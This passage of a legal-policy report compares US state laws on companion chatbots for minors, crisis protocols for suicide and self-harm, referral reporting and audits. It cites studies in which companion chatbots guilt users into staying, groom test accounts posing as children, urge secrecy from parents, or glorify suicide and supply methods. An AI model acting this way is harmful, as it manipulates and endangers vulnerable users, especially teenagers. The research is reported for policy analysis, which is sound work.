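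Parents can change the default settings by lifting both time limits and turning the memory back on, but they can't switch off the ban on simulated romance or the other conduct rules. Operators must promote the parental controls through reminders and tutorials, and give parents of children under 16 a way to block access completely. The system works best for teenagers with attentive parents, but it still gives some protection to other teenagers because the strict defaults stay in force unless a parent changes them.

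Adam's Law also bars operators from showing a child advertising based on the child's activity across other companies' services, or using personal information from a chat to target the child. They may show labelled advertisements based on the child's age, approximate location, device, or interest in a product during the session. For example, an app may advertise shoes to a teenager who writes that she needs running shoes, but it may not sell her a skin cream by using her statement that she hates her skin.

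The operator may not sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot. It may use or share the information only as far as necessary to provide the service, protect safety and security, or meet legal needs, unless the law authorises otherwise. Adam's Law doesn't specifically mention training new models on children's conversations. An operator would have to argue that the training was necessary to provide or maintain the service, which seems hard to show for a model meant for other products. The statutes in Washington, Oregon and New York have no comparable advertising rules.

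### California's gap in early 2027

California's apparent gap from 1 January to 30 June 2027 affects the conduct rules for minors as well as the notices. The first section of Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January and also removes SB 243's rule on sexual content. The summary by the legislature's lawyers confirms that the bill "would delete those provisions". The new conduct rules, parental defaults, and advertising and data restrictions all expressly start on 1 July.

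Eichen and Leong likewise say the law takes effect on 1 January and describe the old provisions as repealed, but they don't discuss a gap. Losing the rule on sexual content is more serious than losing the notices. If the app sent the 15-year-old a sexually explicit picture of a fictional adult in March 2027, the rule that applied in December 2026 would no longer be in either California statute. Other laws would still apply, including the criminal laws against child sexual abuse material and against knowingly giving harmful sexual material to minors.

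SB 300 might have closed the gap. It would have amended the same section of SB 243, keeping the rules for minors and extending the rule on sexual content from images to any material. If it had become law after Adam's Law, its version of the section could have prevailed. The Senate passed it 38-0, but on 30 August 2026 it went to the inactive file at Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry's request, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) lists the same last action. The bill lapsed when the two-year session ended.

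The legislature could still restore the old rules with an urgency statute, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds majority in each house, a threshold Adam's Law far exceeded.

### Did New York agree to change Article 48?

New York governors often sign bills on the understanding that legislators will amend them in the next session. In June, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged Hochul to sign this bill "as passed". Reports on the signing by the Associated Press, LaCasse and Yanes (2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*) mention no agreed changes, and all three give 1 January 2027 as the start date.

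The start date of New York's restrictions is still in some doubt. Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memo, in which a governor can record an agreement to amend a law. It also mentions a news report that gave the start date as 1 June 2027, which conflicts with the bill. Hochul's press release gives no date more specific than "in the coming months". An agreement to amend the law wouldn't change it until the legislature passed the amendment, so operators should prepare for 1 January.

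### Evidence of manipulation

Companion apps use some of the techniques on these lists. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) analysed 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered more than a third of them with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that the user would miss something.

The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would leave the app, which may hurt the business in the long run. An operator that measures success by minutes of use could easily miss this.

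These results support the bans on making users feel guilty for leaving, although the participants were adults. They also reveal a weakness in Oregon's SB 1546. Its ban on emotional pressure at parting probably doesn't cover "Before you go, I have a secret to tell you," which works through curiosity and doesn't express loneliness or ask for sympathy. Washington's and California's rules against discouraging breaks fit that message better.

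For *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025), the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had adult researchers pose as children on Character.AI for 50 hours, using accounts registered to minors. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes, and classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation or addiction. Some characters told the supposed children to hide a relationship from their parents.

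The test shows that the characters could behave this way with accounts marked as minors'. It doesn't show how often real teenagers had such conversations, because the researchers chose the characters, wrote the children's messages and judged the harm themselves. Character.AI announced the following month that it would bar users under 18, so the figures don't describe what the company offers minors now.

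The case against sycophancy is partly theoretical. The California committee's analysis of SB 300 quotes researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, who describe an "echo chamber of one". A vulnerable user expresses a distorted belief and the chatbot agrees. The user grows more confident, and the chatbot adapts to that confidence. The researchers expect personalisation to make this worse, which would support limits on memory as well as on flattery. Their argument concerns vulnerable people in general and doesn't establish that a few compliments harm a typical 15-year-old.

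### Do the bans make chatbots less helpful to teenagers?

Yanes cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Critics fear the new rules will make chatbots colder to these users, or that minors will lose access to them altogether, as the Business Council of New York State warned about Article 48.

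In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter about the March draft of Adam's Law, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies raised the more specific objection that the draft didn't clearly separate harmful conduct from ordinary, good-faith interaction. They asked, in effect, how an operator should tell a general wellness suggestion from an attempt to "diagnose or treat" a child, and warned that such doubts might discourage companies from offering tools at all. The final law still doesn't explain how to tell the two apart. Advice to put the phone away an hour before bed is presumably allowed, but advice to take a sleeping aid for insomnia may not be.

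Washington's ban on prompting a minor to return for emotional support raises a similar difficulty. A school counsellor might tell a pupil to come back if she feels sad again. The same sentence from a chatbot matches the first technique on Washington's list, even if the wording is kind. A teenager with no adult to confide in could be worse off without that invitation.

Supporters answer that a chatbot can't offer what a counsellor does. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California wrote in support of SB 300 that vulnerable young people may treat companion chatbots as trusted confidants, although the chatbots can't respond with appropriate clinical or safety judgment. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), Common Sense Media's fact sheet for Article 48, argues that when teenagers using general assistants move from homework to personal matters, they are more likely to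 take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. It also says that one in three teenagers found talking to AI companions as satisfying as talking to real friends, though an opponent could cite that figure as evidence of a benefit.

Most of the rules allow a supportive answer. If the teenager writes that her friends have excluded her, the chatbot can reply, "That sounds painful. Is there someone you trust who you could talk to about it?" This responds to what she wrote without claiming feelings or a relationship, so it should be acceptable in all four states. Adam's Law also expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. The adolescents in Kim, Xie and Yang's study found the factual chatbot about as helpful as the caring one, although the more anxious adolescents tended to prefer the caring one.

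The objection is therefore fairly weak against Washington's and Oregon's lists, which mostly target pressure and deception that a helpful chatbot doesn't need. It is stronger against New York's law, because an operator can't easily remove every opinion, compliment and implied relationship from a chatbot's conversation. Some companies may find it simpler to exclude minors, as Character.AI did before most of these laws existed.

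## What must happen when a user mentions suicide or self-harm?

In all four states, an operator may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a crisis protocol that covers users of any age. If a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot must refer them to a hotline or a similar service. Only Oregon requires a further response if the user keeps expressing such thoughts after the referral. From 1 July 2027, California will add duties towards children in imminent danger, which can include telling a parent. In tests from 2026, general assistants almost always gave a referral when a user stated suicidal thoughts outright. Several did much worse when signs of distress appeared gradually, and the two companion apps in one large test rarely gave referrals.

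### The four protocols

The table compares the rules that apply to all users. "Suicidal ideation", the term in the statutes, means thinking about suicide, with or without a plan.

| Step | HB 2225 | SB 1546 | SB 243 | Article 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to detect | Suicidal ideation and self-harm, including eating disorders | Ideation or intent concerning suicide or self-harm | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Suicidal ideation or self-harm |
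| Method | Reasonable | Evidence-based | Evidence-based, but perhaps only for reporting | Reasonable efforts |
| Referral | Appropriate crisis resources, including a hotline or text line | Contact details and a link for 988, or for a youth line if the user is under 25 | Crisis services, including a hotline or text line | Crisis services such as 988 or a text line |
| Content to prevent | Encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it | Encouraging suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | "Suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" | No rule |
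| If the user carries on | No specific rule | Additional intervention based on clinical best practice | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Washington's detection rule is the broadest because HB 2225 expressly includes eating disorders. If a 15-year-old in Seattle writes that she has eaten nothing since Monday and still feels fat, the operator needs a method to detect this. The referral must include a suicide hotline or crisis text line, so a link to an eating disorder clinic may not be enough on its own. Adam's Law and Article 48 also mention disordered eating, but they only restrict what a chatbot may tell minors about it.

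The statutes define neither "reasonable" nor "evidence-based". A filter that looks for a few phrases such as "kill myself" might once have counted as reasonable, but that is harder to defend now that language models can recognise less direct statements. In Oregon, the operator should at least be able to point to tests of its method, such as how often it agreed with clinicians. California also requires evidence-based methods, but that requirement appears among SB 243's reporting rules and refers to "measuring" suicidal ideation, so it is unclear whether it covers detection during a conversation or only the figures that operators report. None of the four laws limits the share of crises that a detector may miss.

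Oregon has the most specific referral rule. The chatbot must give contact details and a link for 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may instead refer them to an accredited youth line that offers peer support. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025), the protocol rule in Article 47, lists 988 only as an example. An operator that always shows 988's number and link meets the referral rules in all four states.

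The laws differ more on what the chatbot must not write. Suppose the 40-year-old asks how much of a common medicine would be fatal, and the character answers neutrally. Washington's rule covers this answer because it describes how to commit self-harm, although the operator could show that it had taken reasonable measures to prevent such answers. In Oregon, the operator could argue that a neutral answer doesn't encourage self-harm.

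California's wording is vaguer. "Suicide content" could literally include a supportive conversation about suicide, though legislators almost certainly didn't mean that, because a referral to a suicide hotline would then count too. In New York, only Article 48 expressly bars outputs that promote or facilitate suicide, and that rule stops applying to the 40-year-old once the operator has established that he is an adult.

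### Oregon's additional intervention

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that only a minority of people call a crisis line when a search engine shows them one, and that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. They add that current laws don't specify how a chatbot should respond when a user declines a referral. Oregon's law comes closest to doing so.

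If a user continues to express suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent after the referral, the text that the Oregon Legislative Assembly passed requires the operator to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how its chatbot provides additional intervention. The law doesn't describe the intervention, but sending the same link again is unlikely to count as "additional".

Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from gatekeeper training, a suicide-prevention course for people with no clinical background. Participants learn to raise the subject of suicide openly, encourage the person to get help and connect them with someone who can provide it. Much of this is finding out what stops someone from seeking help. If a teenager says her parents would overhear a call, the chatbot can suggest texting 988 instead.

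Oregon's duty has a gap, however. An operator could argue that a user who answers "I don't want to call anyone" or changes the subject has not continued to express suicidal ideation. The text arguably permits a protocol that waits for the user to explicitly repeat the suicidal thought, though such a protocol would be hard to reconcile with clinical best practice.

### A child in imminent danger in California

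Adam's Law adds a second protocol for children. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits them must provide timely support within the service, including a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things:

- Notify a parent as soon as practicable, if the child's account is linked to the parent's and the notification doesn't risk serious harm to the child. The operator must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
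- Give the child a direct connection to 988 or an equivalent helpline, for example through a button that starts the call on the child's phone.

The operator may choose between them. An app with such a button does not have to alert a parent to the threat, even if the accounts are linked. Children with linked accounts must still be told in advance that a parent may hear about signs of danger.

Adam's Law doesn't specify who decides whether a threat is credible and imminent, or how. Even professionals find this hard to judge. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. Some may have got worse afterwards, but the figure suggests that an operator that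 acts only on obvious, imminent threats will miss many children at risk.

An operator that has notified a parent must preserve any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm for at least three years, in a usable and exportable form. It may not delete the child's account during that time. Offering the helpline button doesn't by itself trigger this duty.

The duty to preserve records also applies if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot. The quoted phrase could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations, or that the conversations led to it. On the first reading, a teenager's own account of a serious self-inflicted injury is enough to trigger the duty.

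In such a case, the operator must also notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so. This second notification duty isn't limited to linked accounts and has no exception for a parent who might harm the child.

### What none of the laws requires

None of the six statutes requires a human to review the messages. Washington expressly accepts "automated or human-mediated" responses. The statutes also don't require an operator to call the police or an ambulance, even if a user writes that he is about to end his life. The chatbot doesn't have to ask whether the user is safe, end the conversation or check on the user the next day, although clinical best practice in Oregon may call for some of this. The enrolled text of Oregon's SB 1546 doesn't include a duty to "interrupt the conversation when necessary", although the law firm Miller Nash lists one among the state's requirements.

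The laws don't require the operator to tell anyone else when an adult user is in danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died after telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Adam's Law wouldn't have required the operator to notify her parents, because she was an adult.

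### One exchange in four states

Suppose it is September 2027, when all the rules above are in force, and the operator knows the teenager is 15. At 19:50 she writes that she wore long sleeves again so nobody would see her arms. The character replies with the number for the 988 crisis line. She answers that she doesn't want to call anyone and would rather talk to the character. At 20:05 she writes, "I'll probably do it again tonight."

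Her first message only hints at self-harm. If the app had missed it, the operator could have argued in any of the four states that the message wasn't clear enough to trigger the protocol. That argument would be much weaker for the message at 20:05.

In Seattle, the phone number is a sufficient referral, and the message at 20:05 calls for another referral. The law doesn't require anything further, and its rules on manipulation limit how the character may show concern. If the character asks her to come back and tell it how the night went, it is arguably prompting a minor to return for emotional support, the first manipulative technique on Washington's list.

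In Portland, the referral must include a link, so the number alone isn't enough. The character could have offered a youth line instead, which she might find easier to contact. At 20:05, after the referral, she expresses an intent to harm herself, so the operator's plan for additional intervention must take effect.

In New York City, Article 47 requires a referral at 19:50 and another at 20:05. The attorney general could argue that the operator must do more, since the protocol has to "address" self-harm and the statute doesn't limit the protocol to a referral. Article 48 makes a follow-up harder. The character can ask "Are you safe right now?" in direct response to her message. But if she turns to her homework and the character asks again half an hour later, this could count as an unprompted question about her emotions under the New York State Senate's text.

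In Los Angeles, the default time limit may end the conversation before she can send the second message, because she has been chatting since 18:00 and reaches the two-hour limit at 20:00. Adam's Law has no crisis exception to its time limits. A careful operator would leave the referral and a helpline button on the screen after the chat closes.

If a parent has lifted the limits, the message at 20:05 gets through and the operator has to decide whether it shows a credible and imminent threat. The message names an act and a time, so it probably does. The operator must then notify the girl's mother or connect the girl to a helpline. The word "again" suggests she has already harmed herself. If the operator knows the earlier injury was serious, it may have to notify a parent and preserve the conversation whichever option it chooses.

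### How well do chatbots detect and answer a crisis?

Current chatbots handle a direct statement of suicidal thoughts well. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with such a statement. The chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of them it did so in its first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific service.

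The simulated user then refused help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

Persistence alone is a poor measure of safety, though. After refusals, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of its replies but urged outside help in fewer than 3%. Across the 17 chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help also asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. An operator that relied on a model's default behaviour would therefore have little evidence that it followed clinical best practice in Oregon.

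The chatbots that stopped referring users sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Such replies to a minor could violate Washington's and California's rules against encouraging emotional reliance.

Distress that emerges gradually is harder to handle. Peart and colleagues wrote nine scenarios with three mental health support workers in London. In each, a user asked for help with everyday tasks over 21 messages and revealed five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The signs either all appeared in the last message or were spread over the conversation. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable response for each scenario.

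| Model | Met the standard with all signs in one message | Met the standard with signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The standard was demanding. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested some form of support in 71% of conversations, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. Most of these failures probably wouldn't violate the four crisis protocols, because none of the signs was an explicit statement of crisis. The researchers criticise the California and New York laws for applying only to expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm.

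Both studies tested the models without the instructions and filters that a finished app may add. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants. Another AI system played six people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The crisis referral rate was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general assistants.

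The companion apps did worst when the simulated user had a concrete plan. In 170 of 240 such conversations, they glorified suicide, pushed the user towards acting or provided a method at least once. Character.AI's characters fully recognised the danger in 62% to 88% of conversations when users had only suicidal thoughts, but in 17% to 28% when users had a plan.

An AI judge classified the replies. The simulated users were Singaporean, so the test doesn't show what the apps would have sent to users in California or New York, where referrals were already mandatory. One of the three Character.AI characters was designed to be a bully, which probably made the results worse, but the gap in referrals is too large for that character alone to explain. The operator of the invented companion app could not assume that a model would respond to a crisis the same way after being given a persona.

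A chatbot can also recognise a crisis but give incomplete help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the user messages. In 35.3% of the cases where a model fully recognised the crisis, its reply lacked at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. In a sample of 200 of these incomplete replies, 77% named a crisis line or emergency service and 5.5% offered no route to human help.

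The models scored 70.7% with users under 18 and 71.0% with adults, but the test didn't examine whether the answers suited a teenager. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which a chatbot gave harmful answers, including a step-by-step suicide plan, to a fictional 13-year-old 44% of the time. The review also reports that most chatbots in other tests gave crisis resources to simulated teenagers, and that newer models handled direct statements better than older ones.

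Long conversations are a further problem for an app that people use for four hours an evening. According to *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that safeguards "can be less reliable in long interactions". In *MindEval* (2025), a test of general mental health support, models performed considerably worse when conversations grew from 20 to 40 turns. Rein and colleagues' models scored 74.2% on single exchanges and 68.5% on conversations that mostly had three user messages, though the researchers caution that the longer tasks may simply have been harder.

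### False alarms, scripted replies and parents

A sensitive detector will sometimes send a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it, such as a student writing about a suicide in a novel. Nepal and colleagues cite research arguing that safety training can make chatbots less clinically helpful because they insert crisis resources where they don't belong. The laws give operators little reason to avoid this, because a missed crisis can lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary referral violates none of the protocols.

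Showing a crisis line number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm compared with missing a crisis, so some overreaction is justified. Overreaction becomes a problem if users learn to ignore the message or avoid the subject, or if a filter blocks the reply entirely. Rein and colleagues found a model that returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations with escalating distress but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, the most dangerous kind.

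Scripted referrals raise a different concern, because adolescents may stop a conversation that doesn't feel genuine, according to *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*. Some models also close the conversation themselves. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the tested model invited users at risk to continue in only 14% of its replies. A person who has just confided in a chatbot could take this as a rejection.

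The protocols don't force operators to respond this way. They require a referral, and Oregon prescribes some of its contents, but the chatbot can still acknowledge what the user wrote and ask about their safety. Nepal and colleagues concede that it is unclear how long the chatbot should keep urging outside help. Clinicians also disagree about what makes a good reply. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly because they gave different weight to safety, engagement and cultural context. Oregon's "clinical best practices" may therefore support several different protocols.

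Parental notification could discourage teenagers from confiding. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, people who believed an interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose personal matters than people who believed it was human. A warning that a parent may hear about the conversation could remove that advantage. Some teenagers might move to an app without linked accounts or stop mentioning self-harm. Notification could also endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive.

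Adam's Law answers part of this objection. It limits notification before any known injury to imminent threats, the child learns about it, and the operator must not notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm. But the operator may not know about the abuse unless the child has mentioned it. The helpline option avoids this danger, though it depends on a frightened teenager pressing the button. A parent can act when she won't, for instance by staying with her or taking her to a hospital. If the accounts are linked and nothing suggests that the parent is a danger, using both options would be safer than using either alone.

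## What must companies publish, report and have audited?

Washington, Oregon and California require operators to publish their crisis protocols and disclose how many crisis referrals they make each year. New York's Article 47 requires neither. These numbers will be hard to compare, because the statutes don't define what counts as one referral and don't require operators to report how many people use the chatbot. From 1 July 2027, California's Adam's Law also requires operators that admit children to assess risks before a release, and the largest of them must hire independent auditors by 2029.

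### Protocols and referral counts

Washington's HB 2225, as passed by the Legislature, requires an operator to disclose the details of its crisis protocol and the number of referrals it issued in the previous calendar year. Both must appear on its website and in any app that offers the chatbot. The operator doesn't have to send the figures to a state agency.

In Oregon, the operator must publish its protocol on its website. By 31 December each year, it must also post a public report containing the protocol and the number of referrals in the previous calendar year. According to the *SB 1546 Staff Measure Summary* (Hart, 2026), operators would originally have reported to the Oregon Health Authority, which would have published a summary. The Oregon Legislative Assembly dropped this plan, so anyone comparing operators has to find each company's report.

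California's SB 243 requires operators to publish their protocols on their websites, and Adam's Law keeps that requirement. From 1 July 2027, operators must also send an annual report on their protocols and the number of referrals they made to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. The office must post data from the reports online. California will be the only one of the four states to collect operators' figures in one place.

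Article 47 has no comparable duty. Its full text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), consists of definitions, the crisis protocol, the notices, enforcement, and a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down part of it. An operator in New York must have a crisis protocol but doesn't have to show it to users or parents.

| Law | Crisis protocol | Referral count | First count |
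|---|---|---|---|
| HB 2225 | On the website and in the app | In the same places | From 1 January 2027, for 2026 |
| SB 1546 | On the website and in the annual report | In a public report by 31 December each year | By 31 December 2027, for 2026 |
| SB 243 | On the website and in the annual report | In a report to the Office of Suicide Prevention | From 1 July 2027, for 2026 |
| Article 47 | No duty to publish | No duty to count | None |

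Oregon's first figures may be of little use because they cover referrals "under" SB 1546, which was not in force in 2026. An operator could therefore report zero for that year, and the first real count, for 2027, may not appear until December 2028. Washington does not limit its count to referrals made under its own statute, so an app that gave referrals in 2026, as California and New York already required, arguably has to publish that number in Washington on 1 January 2027.

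None of the three states specifies how detailed a published protocol must be. In Oregon, it should at least include the plan for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, because that plan is part of the protocol. Oregon and California use the phrase "evidence-based methods" without defining it, and companies can easily repeat it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, writes that its assessment of safety concerns reported by users or third parties "incorporates evidence-based methods" for judging how specific and imminent a suicide risk is. Parents can't tell from such a statement how often the method misses someone.

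### Why the counts will be hard to compare

The number of crisis referrals an operator reports depends on how it counts them. Crisis resources may appear in a banner or in Claude's own reply, according to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*. ChatGPT can guide users towards help in its replies, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* also shows a separate "Help is available" message with details of the 988 hotline. If a reply and a banner above it both show 988, the operator could count one referral or two. If a 15-year-old mentions self-harm at 19:50 and again at 20:05, the operator could count two referrals, or only one if it counts conversations or people.

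The statutes may also cover different groups of users. Washington doesn't limit its definition of a user to people in the state, so its count could include referrals worldwide. Oregon's count most naturally covers people in Oregon, because a company must have the protocol to give "users in this state" access. SB 243 is unclear on this point. A company could therefore publish different totals for the same year and defend each one.

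Even a consistent count of referrals means little without the number of users. Ten thousand referrals would be a lot for an app with 100,000 users and very few for one with 50 million. California operators can't add user numbers to the official report, because the law says it may include "only" the listed information, but they can publish them elsewhere.

The counts are misleading mainly because a better detector produces a higher number. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

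Suppose two firms each have a million weekly users, and 1,500 users at each firm show such signs in one week. Each firm counts a referred person only once. Firm A has a sensitive detector and Firm B has a poor one.

| Users in one week | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and referred | 1,350 | 450 |
| Not at risk but referred | 5,000 | 500 |
| Published count | 6,350 | 950 |
| At risk but not referred | 150 | 1,050 |

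Firm B misses seven times as many people at risk as Firm A, but Firm A's count is nearly seven times as high, so a newspaper might conclude that Firm A's chatbot is more dangerous. If Firm B bought a better detector, its count would rise and its product would seem to have got worse. The counting method could also hide the difference between the firms. If Firm B counted every message that showed a hotline number, and each person it referred saw seven, its total would be 6,650.

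Firm A wrongly flags only 0.5% of users who aren't at risk, but there are so many of these users that they receive almost four in five of its referrals. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Some of the extra referrals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a detector that also flags fictional scenarios about suicide and then shows a banner, so a novelist could add to the referral count.

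OpenAI's estimates of suicidal signs in chats depend heavily on the definition used. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of users showed explicit signs in a given week. The company warned that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly and that later figures may not be comparable. Multiplying the weekly share of users by 52 would not give a yearly share, because the same person may be at risk in many weeks.

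Even so, a share of users is more informative than the totals the states require. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. None of the reporting rules requires such a figure, although emotional dependency was one of the Washington legislature's main reasons for passing HB 2225.

California considered requiring more revealing counts. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of SB 243 would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred, whether the user expressed it or the chatbot prompted it. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists two numbers, one for ideation detected in users and one for the times a chatbot brought up the subject. The public could have learned something about the chatbot's conduct from the second number.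 Legislators replaced both with the number of referrals, which is easier to log. To compare operators properly, the Office of Suicide Prevention would need their user numbers, a common definition of a referral, and each detector's miss rate on the same set of test conversations.

### Risk assessments, safety policies and incident reports

Adam's Law tries to find problems before children use the product. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must carry out a risk assessment before it releases a companion chatbot or changes one substantially. The assessment covers four kinds of harm:

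- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- illegal discrimination

The operator must summarise its test results and describe its methods, including any public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no tests of its own. This rule is sensible for companion apps because a standard benchmark may test the underlying model without the persona the operator has added. The operator must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found and document them.

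A change is substantial if it materially alters how the chatbot works or performs. The invented app's operator would need a new assessment if it replaced the underlying language model, but probably not if it only changed the character's hairstyle. An app already on the market on 1 July 2027 apparently needs no assessment until its next substantial change.

The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 required an assessment every year, using data from actual use. The final law contains neither requirement, though some summaries still describe the annual duty. A problem that develops over months, such as a teenager's growing dependence on the character, could therefore go unassessed until the operator next updates the product.

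The public can read a child safety policy on the operator's website, but not the assessment. The policy describes at a high level how the chatbot prevents harm and how the operator checks ages, handles children's data, sets the defaults and responds to crises. An operator that bars children only has to describe its age checks. An operator that admits them must also test, by 1 January 2028 and every two years after that, whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. This test could matter a great deal for parental controls, which help only if parents can find them.

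From July 2027, Adam's Law requires operators to give outsiders a way to report child safety incidents. A teacher who sees a disturbing conversation on a pupil's phone, for example, could report it without having an account. The law doesn't require operators to reply or to publish the reports, whereas the July draft would have let people read other people's reports. By 1 January 2028, California's attorney general must open a separate channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots, which adults can use too.

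### Independent audits and AB 1405

An operator that admits children must have its first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases the chatbot if that is later. It must then have an audit every two years, plus an extra one before any substantial change that, by its own assessment, increases the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt until 1 January 2032.

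Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section. The second applies if AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, also takes effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), one day before Newsom signed Adam's Law. California laws passed in 2026 usually take effect on 1 January 2027, so operators can expect the second version to apply.

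Under the first version, the lead auditor would have certified the results under penalty of perjury. The second version omits this requirement, although the legislature's lawyers still mention it in their summary of Adam's Law. It also omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence, because AB 1405 has its own. Registered auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their independence, review systems they helped to build, or let staff seek a job with the company during the audit. They must also disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, which matters because Adam's Law lets a company restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

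Companies must finish their first audits under Adam's Law by 1 January 2029, but the state doesn't begin issuing auditor registration numbers until that day. The first auditors will therefore mostly work in 2028 without registration, but AB 1405's independence rules are written for registered auditors. For that first round, Adam's Law requires little more than an "independent third-party auditor".

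The auditor examines the company's policies, internal controls and safety tests, and describes any material departure from the law. Adam's Law does not expressly require the auditor to talk to the chatbot. The audit covers only compliance with Adam's Law. None of the reporting rules in Washington, Oregon or California requires an audit of the referral counts.

Within 30 business days of receiving the audit report, the operator must send a summary to the attorney general, and a responsible officer must confirm that it is accurate. Within 90 days, the operator must post a high-level summary online. The operator is responsible for both summaries, so the public will read the operator's account of the auditor's findings. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause, but it stays confidential. Under the July draft, the attorney general would have received every report and been required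 to publish an annual report on the audits, and researchers would have had access to some of the audit data.

### Is the cost justified?

For the invented companion app, assuming that it admits minors and its operator earns less than $500 million a year, the main dates are these:

| Date | New duty |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Publish the protocol in Washington and Oregon, and the referral count in Washington |
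| 1 July 2027 | Begin annual reports in California, publish a child safety policy, open an incident channel and assess risks before new releases |
| 31 December 2027 | Post the first annual report in Oregon |
| 1 January 2028 | Complete the first test of the safety features with children and parents |
| 1 January 2032 | Comply with the audit rules |

The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, told California's legislators that risk assessments and audits would burden small companies disproportionately. Simple arithmetic supports this claim, since a hypothetical $200,000 audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $2 million a year and 0.04% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million.

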